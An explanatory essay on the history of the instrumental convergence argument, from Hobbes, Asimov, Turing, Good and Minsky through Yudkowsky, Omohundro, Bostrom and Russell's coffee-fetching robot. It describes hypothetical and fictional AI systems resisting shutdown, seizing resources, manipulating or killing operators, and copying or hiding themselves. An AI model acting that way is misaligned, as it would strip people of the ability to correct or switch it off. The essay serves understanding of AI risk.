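# Instrumental convergence outside rationalist writing: separate derivations or a borrowed idea?

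## What is instrumental convergence, and what counts as rediscovering it?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims will pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources or control. In debates about artificial intelligence, it supports the worry that a machine with a harmless purpose might resist shutdown or take things that people need, even though nobody programmed it to be hostile. The two best-known statements of the claim come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012. Most people who know the argument associate it with the rationalist community, the writers and researchers around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the website LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). Bostrom's institute at Oxford had close ties to that community.

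Three computer scientists outside the rationalist community have since argued for instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, uses the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, have their own versions. How much the three men's agreement supports the argument depends partly on whether they worked it out themselves or picked it up from others.

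### The argument in steps

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. A woman driving to see her sister has the visit as her final goal, and stopping for petrol is an instrumental one. Drivers on their way to weddings, funerals and football matches stop at the same pumps, so someone who knew nothing about their destinations could still predict that many of them would refuel. The argument about machines has the same shape:

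1. An agent has a final goal, and its success depends on what happens in the future.
2. The agent can plan. It predicts what would follow from the actions open to it, including actions that affect the agent itself, and chooses those that serve the goal best.
3. If the agent is off, or has little power to act, success becomes less likely.
4. So the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown and to gain resources and control, and it will act on that reason unless something outweighs it.
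5. Step 3 holds for a great many final goals, so agents with no final goal in common will still share these instrumental ones.

The reason in step 4 comes entirely from the final goal, and no step assumes that the agent fears death or loves power. The reason disappears once the agent is no longer needed to achieve the goal, just as a driver with a full tank has no reason to stop for gas.

Planning is an obvious target for critics of instrumental convergence. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the program's search space. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, which consider only legal moves and so cannot consider stopping someone from pulling the plug. The argument for instrumental convergence applies instead to agents whose plans cover the world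 that contains their own hardware.

Others challenge the "unless" in step 4. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reports Mark Waser's objection that cooperation and trade are also convergent goals, which should make intelligent systems ethical. The paper puts the instrumental convergence argument into a simple mathematical model, in which agents trade only while trade brings them more than taking by force would.

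### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* went online in November 2007 and came out the following February in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth. Omohundro argues there that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will tend to do six things:

- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals as a utility function (a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is) and act like the rational agents of economic theory;
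- protect that utility function from modification;
- protect their internal measure of success from corruption, so that they do not simply fake a high score;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

He calls these drives, by which he means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

The *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) sets out the reasoning in two stages. Doing anything uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), and an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes them. Suppose it prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive in circles, burning fuel without ever ending up better off by its own standards. A system that can rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such loops, along with the betting errors that let a bookmaker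 win whatever happens. Omohundro relies on a theorem, which grew out of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s, that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of its utility scores weighted by their probability.

The second stage is to work out which actions raise expected utility. More resources help with almost any goal. For most agents, futures in which they are switched off have the lowest possible utility, because the goal then goes unmet. A chess program would therefore try to stay on even if its programmer had never considered that it might.

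Omohundro qualifies these claims. He told the Summit that agents need not follow a drive that their top-level goals contradict, but that "there is an economic cost to not doing them". Designers can cap an agent's use of resources, though he expects the pressure to acquire more to persist. The *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his March 2008 presentation, describes three unusual cases in which a system would change its own utility function: the function might refer to its own stored value, it might take up so much memory that the system benefits from deleting unused parts, or the system might visibly adopt a desire for revenge to deter an attacker. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that if you want to play good chess, and cannot play when off, you should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends. He makes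 an exception for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) gave instrumental convergence its name and its most careful wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. His thesis is that attaining several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

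The wording allows for exceptions, and Bostrom gives many. His argument for self-preservation covers agents whose final goal extends some way into the future, and it gives them a reason to care about survival "to some degree". A software agent that can copy itself may not care about losing any particular copy, since its goal's survival matters more than its body's. An agent may even change its final goals to make its promises credible, to satisfy or frustrate others who care what its goals are, to fulfil a goal about its own character, or to save storage space. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. New technology is worth acquiring only if its benefits justify the effort of getting it and learning to use it.

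Bostrom allows that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if they cannot expand easily or if they have rivals of similar power. He does not expect a superintelligence without rivals to hold back in this way. Even one that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as checking did not require it to give up anything it valued. We cannot use the thesis to predict particular actions, because a very capable agent may find ways to achieve these ends that no human has thought of.

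In a note, Bostrom calls Omohundro's two papers on the subject "pioneering" and says "the underlying idea is the same". He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People with all sorts of aims find it wise to file a tax return, for example, but nobody has a drive to file one. The two arguments also differ in substance. The first stage of Omohundro's requires self-improving systems to find every irrationality they have the resources to fix. Bostrom sees no general reason for that, since an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs. His version doesn't need the theorem from economics, only an agent that is good at matching means to ends.

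### How far the 2008 paper came out of the rationalist community

Omohundro came from academic physics and computer science rather than the rationalist community. The notes to London Futurists' podcast interview *Provably safe AGI, with Steve Omohundro* list degrees in physics and mathematics from Stanford, a physics doctorate from Berkeley and a computer science professorship at the University of Illinois. Singularity Weblog's *Steve Omohundro* also credits him with two programming languages, the 3D graphics system for the software Mathematica, and programs that learned to read lips. By 2007 he was running a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build self-improving software. Any graduate student of microeconomics would recognise his premises.

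Judging by the dated texts, however, he first presented the drives in public on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a Singularity Institute conference that drew about 1,000 people. By 1 October his website listed him as a member of the institute's Advisory Board. According to Self-Aware Systems (2009), he spoke to the World Transhumanist Association about AI and human morality sixteen days after the Memphis talk.

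People from the same circle also influenced what the paper said. In Memphis, Omohundro said he had added to it after comments from some of those present, particularly Carl Shulman, whom he credited with the revenge case. Shulman later wrote a manuscript on the drives for the Singularity Institute. Peter (2008), in *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, a blog post from that March, wrote that Omohundro's most important concerns resembled Yudkowsky's, but thought Omohundro was better organised and more likely to persuade mainstream researchers. Peter also reported that Omohundro had largely stopped building intelligent software because he was concerned about how to specify its goals safely. Shulman had contributed to that decision by finding a flaw in Omohundro's design for an AI that would shut itself off after a set time. The AI might act on the small chance that physics is not what it appears to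 be.

The resemblance to Yudkowsky's work was real, and his work came first. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), a near-book-length design for a benevolent AI dated 15 June 2001, has a passage headed "Convergent Subgoals". (A first version was already circulating on 18 April, when Yudkowsky posted the mailing-list message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*) He writes that certain subgoals "will pop up even if not designed", because they serve many different final goals. The main one is to ensure a future that contains an effective agent with the same goals. An AI can do this simply by surviving, but an agent newly arrived from another star would do just as well if it had the same goal system. He also discusses self-enhancement, curiosity, preserving present goals, and converting all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computing material.

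Yudkowsky also gives exceptions. An agent has no reason to keep existing if its goal is its own termination, or once it has achieved a goal that nothing can undo. He was calmer about the subject than his later reputation would suggest. He thought convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem" because a subgoal can't override the final goal it serves, and that the danger lay in getting the final goal wrong. Still, his account includes four of Bostrom's five categories and uses the word "convergent" eleven years before Bostrom.

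### Other reasons a machine might protect itself

Instrumental reasoning is one of four grounds for expecting machines to protect themselves, and many supposed rediscoveries of it rely on one of the other three.

Designers may build self-preservation into a system. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock before the battery runs flat because an engineer wrote that rule. Selection may also favour self-preservation. Where systems reproduce, or where people copy some versions and discard others, traits that help a version last will spread without any planning. Finally, a program trained on human writing can imitate our attachment to life.

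Bostrom says that a superintelligence's goals might also be predicted from its designers' intentions or from a human template, such as a digitally copied brain, but he treats both methods as separate from his own thesis. Yudkowsky discusses selection. In the same document that predicts convergent subgoals, he argues that selfishness is "an evolved trait". On his account, human goals centre on the self because evolution worked on individuals, and an AI without that history would not have self-centred goals. He could therefore consistently reject innate selfishness as a reason to expect self-preservation in an AI and still expect self-preservation as a convergent subgoal. The Singularity Institute later treated AIs that develop under evolutionary pressure as a separate case, since selection would shape them for fitness.

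Unlike the other reasons to stay on, the instrumental reason depends on the machine's final goal. If shutting down would serve that goal, the instrumental reason to stay on would disappear and the machine would have a reason to switch itself off, but the engineer's rule, the selected habit and the imitated fear would all remain.

Authors do not always observe these distinctions. Omohundro wrote in 2016 that the drives apply to anything "trying to accomplish something", and his examples include insect hives and bacteria. But a bacterium makes no plans, and selection, rather than the five steps above, explains why it swims away from poison. Likewise, a scientist who expects machines to defend themselves because all living things do has not rediscovered instrumental convergence, even if the conclusion sounds similar.

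### Telling a rediscovery from a restatement

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in a 1961 paper that "multiples", discoveries that two or more people make independently, are the normal pattern in science, because researchers who share a body of knowledge can take the same next step. He and Elinor Barber closely examined 264 multiples, most with two discoverers. Instrumental convergence is a good candidate for a multiple, because planning, goals and off switches are familiar topics in computer science and the argument is simple. A professor could find it unaided, but could also hear it in conversation and later forget having heard it.

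Each statement of the argument falls into one of three grades. It is a separate derivation if its author had no known exposure to an earlier statement. If the author had met the argument but reached it from their own premises, they took their own route after exposure. It is a restatement if the author passes on what they learned from others, perhaps with a new example.

Several kinds of evidence help to assign the grade. Dates settle the direction of any borrowing, since Yudkowsky cannot have taken the idea from a paper that appeared seven years after his own. A citation proves that an author knew of the earlier work, but a missing citation doesn't prove the opposite. *The Superintelligent Will* cites two later works by Yudkowsky but not the 2001 document, which Bostrom may well have known. Acquaintance shows that one author had the opportunity to learn the idea from another. Authors' own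 accounts are the best guide to how they reached the idea, though faulty memory or a wish for credit can distort them.

Distinctive details shared by two versions can be the strongest evidence of borrowing, provided that the argument itself does not require them. Any version will mention staying on and gathering resources, but it need not mention that an agent might trim its utility function to save storage or adopt a new goal to make a commitment believable. Omohundro gave both as exceptions to goal preservation in 2008, and Bostrom did the same in 2012, citing a paper by Shulman for the second. Even without Bostrom's note acknowledging Omohundro, that overlap would suggest borrowing.

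Omohundro's paper is harder to grade. He traced his argument to von Neumann, and its stage about vulnerabilities has no counterpart in Yudkowsky's passage on convergent subgoals. According to the London Futurists podcast notes, he had the idea during his Illinois years, which ended before the Singularity Institute existed, but one line in a biography is weak evidence. The earliest dated text is from 2007, at the institute's own conference, and whether he had read Yudkowsky by then is unknown. The likeliest grade is "own route after exposure", because the foundations were his but the contact was too close to safely call the derivation separate.

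Whether experts derived the argument separately matters when people cite their agreement as evidence in itself. It doesn't affect whether the argument is valid, which anyone can check by going through the five steps. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Endorsements from two experts who judge independently then multiply the odds that the claim is true by sixteen. If the second expert merely repeats what the first taught, the factor is still four. If the second learned the argument from the first and then tested it hard, the factor falls somewhere in between, depending on how much of the testing was their own.

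## Who made the argument before 2008?

Omohundro's paper went online in November 2007, so nobody who wrote earlier can have borrowed from it. Earlier statements of the argument therefore show how easily people reach it on their own. If writers in several fields had already made it, a later computer scientist could well have reached it independently too. If they had reached only the conclusion, that machines might take over, then the reasoning is harder to work out than it seems.

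The five steps can serve as a checklist. They begin with an agent that has a final goal and end with the claim that many other goals would lead to the same behaviour.

### Control without a motive

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, but he based this on their abilities alone and gave them no motive for seeking it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk to a Manchester discussion group, he argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Turing's machines outlast people because of what they are made of, and he never describes one acting to keep itself running.

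*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year, in which he imagined people keeping the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he said, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He was troubled by the blow to human pride, but did not ask whether a machine that could outthink its owners would let them turn it off.

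Turing referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, for the idea of a machine takeover. Butler had first predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" in an 1863 newspaper piece, *Darwin Among the Machines*. He thought this would happen through a kind of evolution, in which people keep improving the machines they find useful, as farmers improve cattle, until the machines surpass people. This process doesn't require the machines to have plans, so it could apply even to steam engines. Turing may not have meant the prediction entirely seriously. *Irony with a Point* (2023), a study of his views on intelligent machines, interprets it as irony aimed at intellectuals who feared losing their jobs to machines.

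Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), discussed machines that learn, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat him. Wiener wrote that if we use a machine that we cannot interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". A machine that learns strategy from war games might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points.

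Stuart Russell later emphasized that sentence, but its argument differs from instrumental convergence. Wiener's operators lose control because the machine works too fast for them to see a mistake before the damage is done. His model is the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot remember the spell to stop it. The broom nearly drowns him because it keeps fetching water, without any plan to keep him from the spell book.

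Wiener came closer in a passage about slavery. He wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, yet "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek slave who ended up running his Roman master's affairs. But the Greek had wishes of his own before he was bought, and Wiener did not explain why a machine whose only purpose came from its owner should end up in the same position.

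Samuel replied in *Science* that September, arguing that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer supplied. The idea of derived intentions is missing from Wiener's article. Samuel offered it as reassurance. In the argument for instrumental convergence, it is a reason for worry, because a capable planner might derive an intention to stay switched on from a harmless instruction, but neither Samuel nor Wiener drew that conclusion.

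I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the idea that machines would improve themselves. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote the passage usually leave out this condition. They also leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early.

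Good's condition shows that he saw control as an open question, but he does not explain in the paper why a machine might fail to be docile. His remedy, in a 1959 paper, was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The argument for instrumental convergence implies that a machine with this aim might still resist being switched off, since it could not serve anyone once it was off. A science-fiction writer had already explored this case.

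### Machines that guard the off switch

Peter Turney reproduces Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The Third Law is a built-in rule of self-preservation, like the vacuum cleaner's rule about its dock.

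*The Evitable Conflict* (1950) has a second kind of self-preservation, which serves the goal of protecting humanity. Four great computers, the Machines, run the world economy, but small problems have appeared, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a mercury mine underproducing. The World Co-ordinator suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement of influential people who want to be rid of the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin argues instead that the Machines are applying the First Law to humanity as a whole. Economic upheaval would harm humanity, and nothing would cause more of it than losing the Machines. "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us," she says. In her account, the Machines caused the small failures themselves to make members of the Society lose their positions of influence.

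The story contains four of the five steps, fifty-seven years before Omohundro's paper. The Machines have a final goal and they plan. Their destruction would defeat the goal, so they protect themselves, and in doing so they quietly acquire political control. The story also shows why the source of self-preservation matters. Under the Third Law, a robot must let itself be destroyed if a person orders it to, because obedience ranks higher. But even if a designer ranks survival last, self-preservation derived from the First Law takes on that law's rank and so outranks any order to shut down.

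Asimov's story lacks only the last step of the argument. All four Machines serve the same goal, and Calvin does not suggest that a computer built for some other purpose would behave the same way. Asimov also presents the outcome as probably good.

Cinema audiences met this reasoning in 1968, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, learns that the astronauts intend to disconnect it and kills all but one of them. It tells the survivor: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." The mission alone gives HAL an instrumental reason to prevent its disconnection. But a few minutes later, as the astronaut pulls out its memory, HAL says that it is afraid. The film thus gives HAL two motives for the same behaviour, one derived from its task and the other copied from human beings, and a viewer could easily remember only the second.

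Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film, and two years after its release he published a much more detailed account of a machine defending its power supply. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) reprints the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Lukeprog is the LessWrong account of Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute. Good was answering people who think that we need only be ready to switch the machine off. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they are well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots "to make sure that it is not switched off". It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

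Good described the machine's planning in more practical detail than any earlier author. His machine sees that people control the switch, so it tries to influence them. But Good was answering a question about how to stop a machine "from taking over", so he assumed it would want to. He advised keeping an eye on the machines' motivation "just as we should with politicians". A politician may cling to office to serve a cause or for love of office, and Good does not say which he has in mind.

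In a 1991 article for a newsletter read by AI researchers, Turney wrote that a superintelligent machine might respond to the threat of being killed by copying its software onto several other computers. Omohundro described the same tactic in his 2008 paper. He derived survival from the machine's other goals, whereas Turney listed it with knowledge and power among the things such a machine might want in the first place. At least six of Turney's ten references are works of fiction, which suggests that much of the discussion of the topic in 1991 was in fiction.

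Muehlhauser also found what he calls convergent instrumental goals in a work of fiction, Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*. He says the novel's program comes to seek survival and resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. The label is Bostrom's, and Muehlhauser applied it to the novel thirty-five years after publication. Ryan's program spreads from computer to computer from the start, so its pursuit of more machines comes at least partly from its design.

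### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, usually gets the credit for the first clear example of a machine that seizes resources for an innocent purpose. In his example, someone asks a machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build the computers it needs.

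Minsky's published remarks don't contain this example. In a 1966 passage reprinted by Scientific American, he expected self-improving programs to set off "a rapid evolutionary process" and left open whether people could keep control. He went further in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*. He thought the greatest risk would come from goal-seeking programs "programmed to make themselves grow increasingly powerful", because a slight accident of careless design could then lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. In that scenario people program the machine to grow more powerful, so it doesn't have to work out for itself that power would serve its goals. Muehlhauser dates the afterword to 1983 in a post preserved as Longterm Wiki's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, but Minsky's own online text, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*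 (Minsky 1984), is dated 1 October 1984.

The derived version comes from a conversation in about 1990 between Minsky and Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired. Drexler recalls it in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, he said, a machine trying to play perfect chess might take on the subgoal of turning everything in the universe into computers.

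The earliest known written source for the Riemann version is Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, which calls it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In the glossary, Yudkowsky writes that, as he recalls, he first heard it from Minsky "with a slightly different phrasing". Later accounts add nothing to this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which most people cite for the story, says only that Minsky "once suggested" it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with him, and refers back to Yudkowsky's document. So the example people use to show that the argument predates the rationalist community is first documented, as far as anyone has traced it, within that community.

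Minsky very probably did say something of the kind, since two people remember the same central idea, though they remember different tasks. Drexler's recollection is in one respect weaker evidence than Yudkowsky's, because he wrote it down twenty-five years later, at Bostrom's institute, in a report for people who already knew Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That setting may have sharpened his memory of what Minsky meant. Muehlhauser takes the conversation as proof that Minsky was already arguing that seizing resources is a natural subgoal of "almost any final goal", but Drexler reports only a remark about one goal, chess.

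Chess is the better of the two examples. A perfect game clearly exists, but finding it by exhaustive search would mean checking roughly 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. At a trillion positions per second, a computer would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years, far longer than the age of the universe, so more computers would always help. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to settle an unproved conjecture, and the amount may be modest. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without any machine taking over the planet. That result doesn't refute Minsky, whose machine seizes resources only if it finds that it lacks them, has the means to take them, and has no other goal.

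Yudkowsky was interested in the last of these conditions. He saw two ways for the catastrophe to happen. A machine whose real goal was to help people might take on the proof as a subgoal and fail to notice that dismantling the solar system would harm them. He thought this unlikely, because a machine clever enough to dismantle the solar system would notice the harm. Alternatively, somebody might make the proof the machine's only final goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want the proof for a reason, and want someone to be alive to read it. A machine given the task without those reasons would have no basis for deciding when to stop.

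### People and states

Philosophers and political scientists made the argument in general form long before anyone applied it to computers. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defines a man's power as his present means of obtaining "some future apparent good", which makes power useful whatever he wants. Hobbes then attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

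In the next sentence, Hobbes attributes this desire for power to insecurity, although people often read that line as a claim about greed. A man may be content with moderate power, but he cannot be sure of keeping "the power and means to live well" that he already has unless he acquires more. Kings who are secure at home turn to foreign wars for the same reason. Wanting to live well thus leads to wanting more power only when rivals might take away what one has. Bostrom also linked expansion to rivals, but in the opposite direction, allowing that equally strong rivals might make it not worth the trouble.

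Hobbes took self-preservation as basic rather than deriving it in this way. In *De Cive* (1642) he wrote that a man shuns death by an impulse of nature as strong as the one by which a stone moves downward. Although he treated power as instrumental, his account of survival is a claim about human nature, so we can't infer anything about machines from it.

Kenneth Waltz made the instrumental convergence argument for self-preservation in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), with states in place of machines. He starts from a world with no government above states, so each must look after itself. Beyond the wish to survive, he writes, their aims may vary endlessly, from conquering the world to being left alone. Yet "survival is a prerequisite to achieving any goals that states may have", except the goal of "promoting their own disappearance as political entities". The Republic of Texas had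 such a goal when it joined the United States in 1845. Omohundro made the same exception for a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

Waltz relied on selection as well as planning. He compared states to firms in a market, where those that fail to protect themselves go out of business and the rest learn from their example. Selection would produce a world of states that seek survival even if few governments reasoned well. The two mechanisms support each other in his theory, so the success of its predictions would not show that instrumental reasoning was responsible.

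Political scientists also disagree about how much follows from wanting to survive. Waltz argues that a state's first concern is to keep its position, and that seeking more power is often foolish because it frightens other states into allying against it. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argues that no state can know how much power will be enough or what its neighbours intend, so the safest course is to become the strongest by as wide a margin as possible. The dispute matters for machines because both men accept the instrumental case for survival but disagree about whether it also supports seeking as much power as one can get. The answer depends on circumstances such as how easily others can strike back, which neither the agent's final goal nor its intelligence determines.

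John Rawls made the claim about resources in its most general form. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asks what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, their talents or even their aims in life. He argues that they could still choose because they would want "primary goods", which are "things which it is supposed a rational man wants whatever else he wants". Society distributes some of these goods, namely rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, and income and wealth. Others, including health and intelligence, are natural. Rawls says people with more primary goods can generally expect greater success in carrying out their intentions, whatever their ends.

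Rawls states the last of the five steps explicitly and applies it. Someone behind his veil of ignorance must ask what helps across the whole range of possible goals, as must an engineer who has to predict what an AI will pursue without knowing its final goal. Resources and intelligence appear on both Rawls's list and Bostrom's.

Rawls's argument for primary goods met an objection that also applies to machines. Thomas Nagel pointed out in a 1973 review that primary goods are not equally useful for all ways of life. Money and liberty greatly help someone with private ambitions, but they are much less help to someone whose idea of a good life requires a community of shared belief. A list of things that are useful for most goals can still favour some goals heavily over others. Rawls came to accept that the list could not rest on facts about human wants alone, and in later work he defended primary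 goods as what free and equal citizens need, which is a moral claim. His change of position shows how hard it is to establish that something is useful for "whatever ends", even for humans, who have a great deal in common.

### Measuring a robot's options

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, robotics researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, reached a related idea from a different starting point. They wanted a robot to behave sensibly without an engineer having to write a new measure of success for every task. Inspired by animals, the social sciences and games, they proposed that a robot should seek "empowerment". One of their two papers that year was titled *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

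Empowerment measures how much difference an agent's actions make to what it will later sense. Klyubin and his colleagues borrowed the mathematics from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the greatest amount of information that can pass along it. They treated the world as the channel. The robot "sends" an action *A*, and what it "receives" is its later sensor state *S*. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

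*E* = max [ *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*) ]

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later sensor state when the robot's action is unknown, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference measures how much the robot's choice determines that state. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the robot might choose each available action.

In a simple example, a robot on a square grid senses only which cell it is in. It can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Because every action has a certain result, *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different cells the robot can reach with one action. In the centre, all five actions lead to different cells, so empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls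 and have the same result as staying put, which leaves three outcomes and log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits. A robot that is switched off ends up in the same state whatever command it would have given, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0.

The corner also shows why the definition needs a maximum. A robot that picked each of its five actions equally often would stay in place three times out of five, and the channel would carry only 1.37 bits. The robot reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits by choosing actions so that the three outcomes are equally likely.

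Looking two steps ahead widens the gaps. On a five-by-five grid the figures are:

| Robot's position | Cells within one step | Empowerment (bits) | Cells within two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Empowerment measures how much control the robot has over where it ends up, rather than how many outcomes are possible. If the robot is on ice and slides in a random direction whatever it tries to do, it may still end up in any of five cells, but its empowerment is zero because its choice doesn't affect which one.

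A robot that maximises empowerment will leave corners, avoid traps and avoid being switched off, as long as it looks far enough ahead to foresee the danger. Instrumental convergence predicts similar behaviour, but there keeping options open is a means to another goal, whereas Klyubin and his colleagues made having options the robot's final goal.

To see the difference, suppose two robots are each given a parcel to deliver to the corner of a room, after which they should switch off. The robot whose only goal is to complete this job will keep its options open during the delivery, for instance by avoiding a dead end in case the route is blocked. It will then give up those options by going into the corner and shutting down. The robot with the built-in drive ignores the parcel and stays in the middle of the room. It resists being switched off, whatever its owner's goal, because being off always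 scores zero.

Even so, Klyubin and his colleagues relied on the premise behind instrumental convergence, that being able to affect the world is useful for many tasks, when they recommended empowerment as a drive for robots in general. Omohundro used much the same premise to predict the behavior of machines whose designers had not followed such advice.

### Which authors had the whole argument

The table sets each author against the steps. "Partly" means that a step is present in a restricted or unclear form.

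| Author | A final goal, and plans to reach it | Why being off or weak would hurt the goal | A reason to survive or gain control | Holds for many different goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes (1651), on power | Yes | Yes, given rivals | Yes | Yes |
| Asimov (1950) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turing (1951) | No | No | Control, with no reason given | No |
| Wiener (1960) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good (1965) | No | No | No | No |
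| Good (1970) | Partly: plans, but no stated goal | No | Survival and control, with the motive assumed | No |
| Rawls (1971), on resources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waltz (1979), on survival | Partly: selection as well as planning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minsky (about 1990), as Drexler recalls | Yes | Yes | Yes, for resources | Partly: one goal, with an infant for comparison |
| Klyubin and colleagues (2005) | No: options are the goal | Partly | Built in | Partly |

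By 1979, two of the most widely read academic books of their decade had made the general argument about people and states. Asimov had applied it to a machine with a single goal by 1950. Combining the two would have given the whole argument, but Turing, Wiener and Good, who all thought hard about powerful machines, published the conclusion or the warning without the derivation. The earliest full statement about machines with many different goals is Yudkowsky's in 2001, half a century after Turing's talk. That gap suggests the argument is harder to think of than to follow, though it is easy to follow once someone has stated it.

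The writers on machines were also connected to one another. Good had worked with Turing. Minsky traced his interest in how minds work to a robot story by Asimov that he read as a boy, and he too advised Kubrick on *2001*. Asimov's derivation is the only one in the group with no visible earlier source, whereas Waltz knew Hobbes's work well and Rawls had taught it. In 1968, cinema audiences around the world heard HAL give its reason for resisting disconnection, so it is hard to show that any computer scientist who made the argument later had not already met it.

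## What does Stuart Russell's coffee robot prove, and where did he get it?

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, usually argues for instrumental convergence with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot resists being switched off because it cannot deliver coffee once it is off. The example needs no technical background, and Russell's TED talk that includes it has well over a million views. Many people probably know the argument from him without having heard of Omohundro or Bostrom.

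### From a magazine article to a slogan

The earliest dated version is in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, which Russell wrote for the June 2016 issue of *Scientific American*. He argued that a machine with a purpose also acquires a wish to preserve its own existence. Nobody has to build it in, because it is "a logical consequence" of the fact that a dead machine cannot achieve its purpose. A robot told only to fetch coffee therefore has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, and even to kill anyone who might get in its way.

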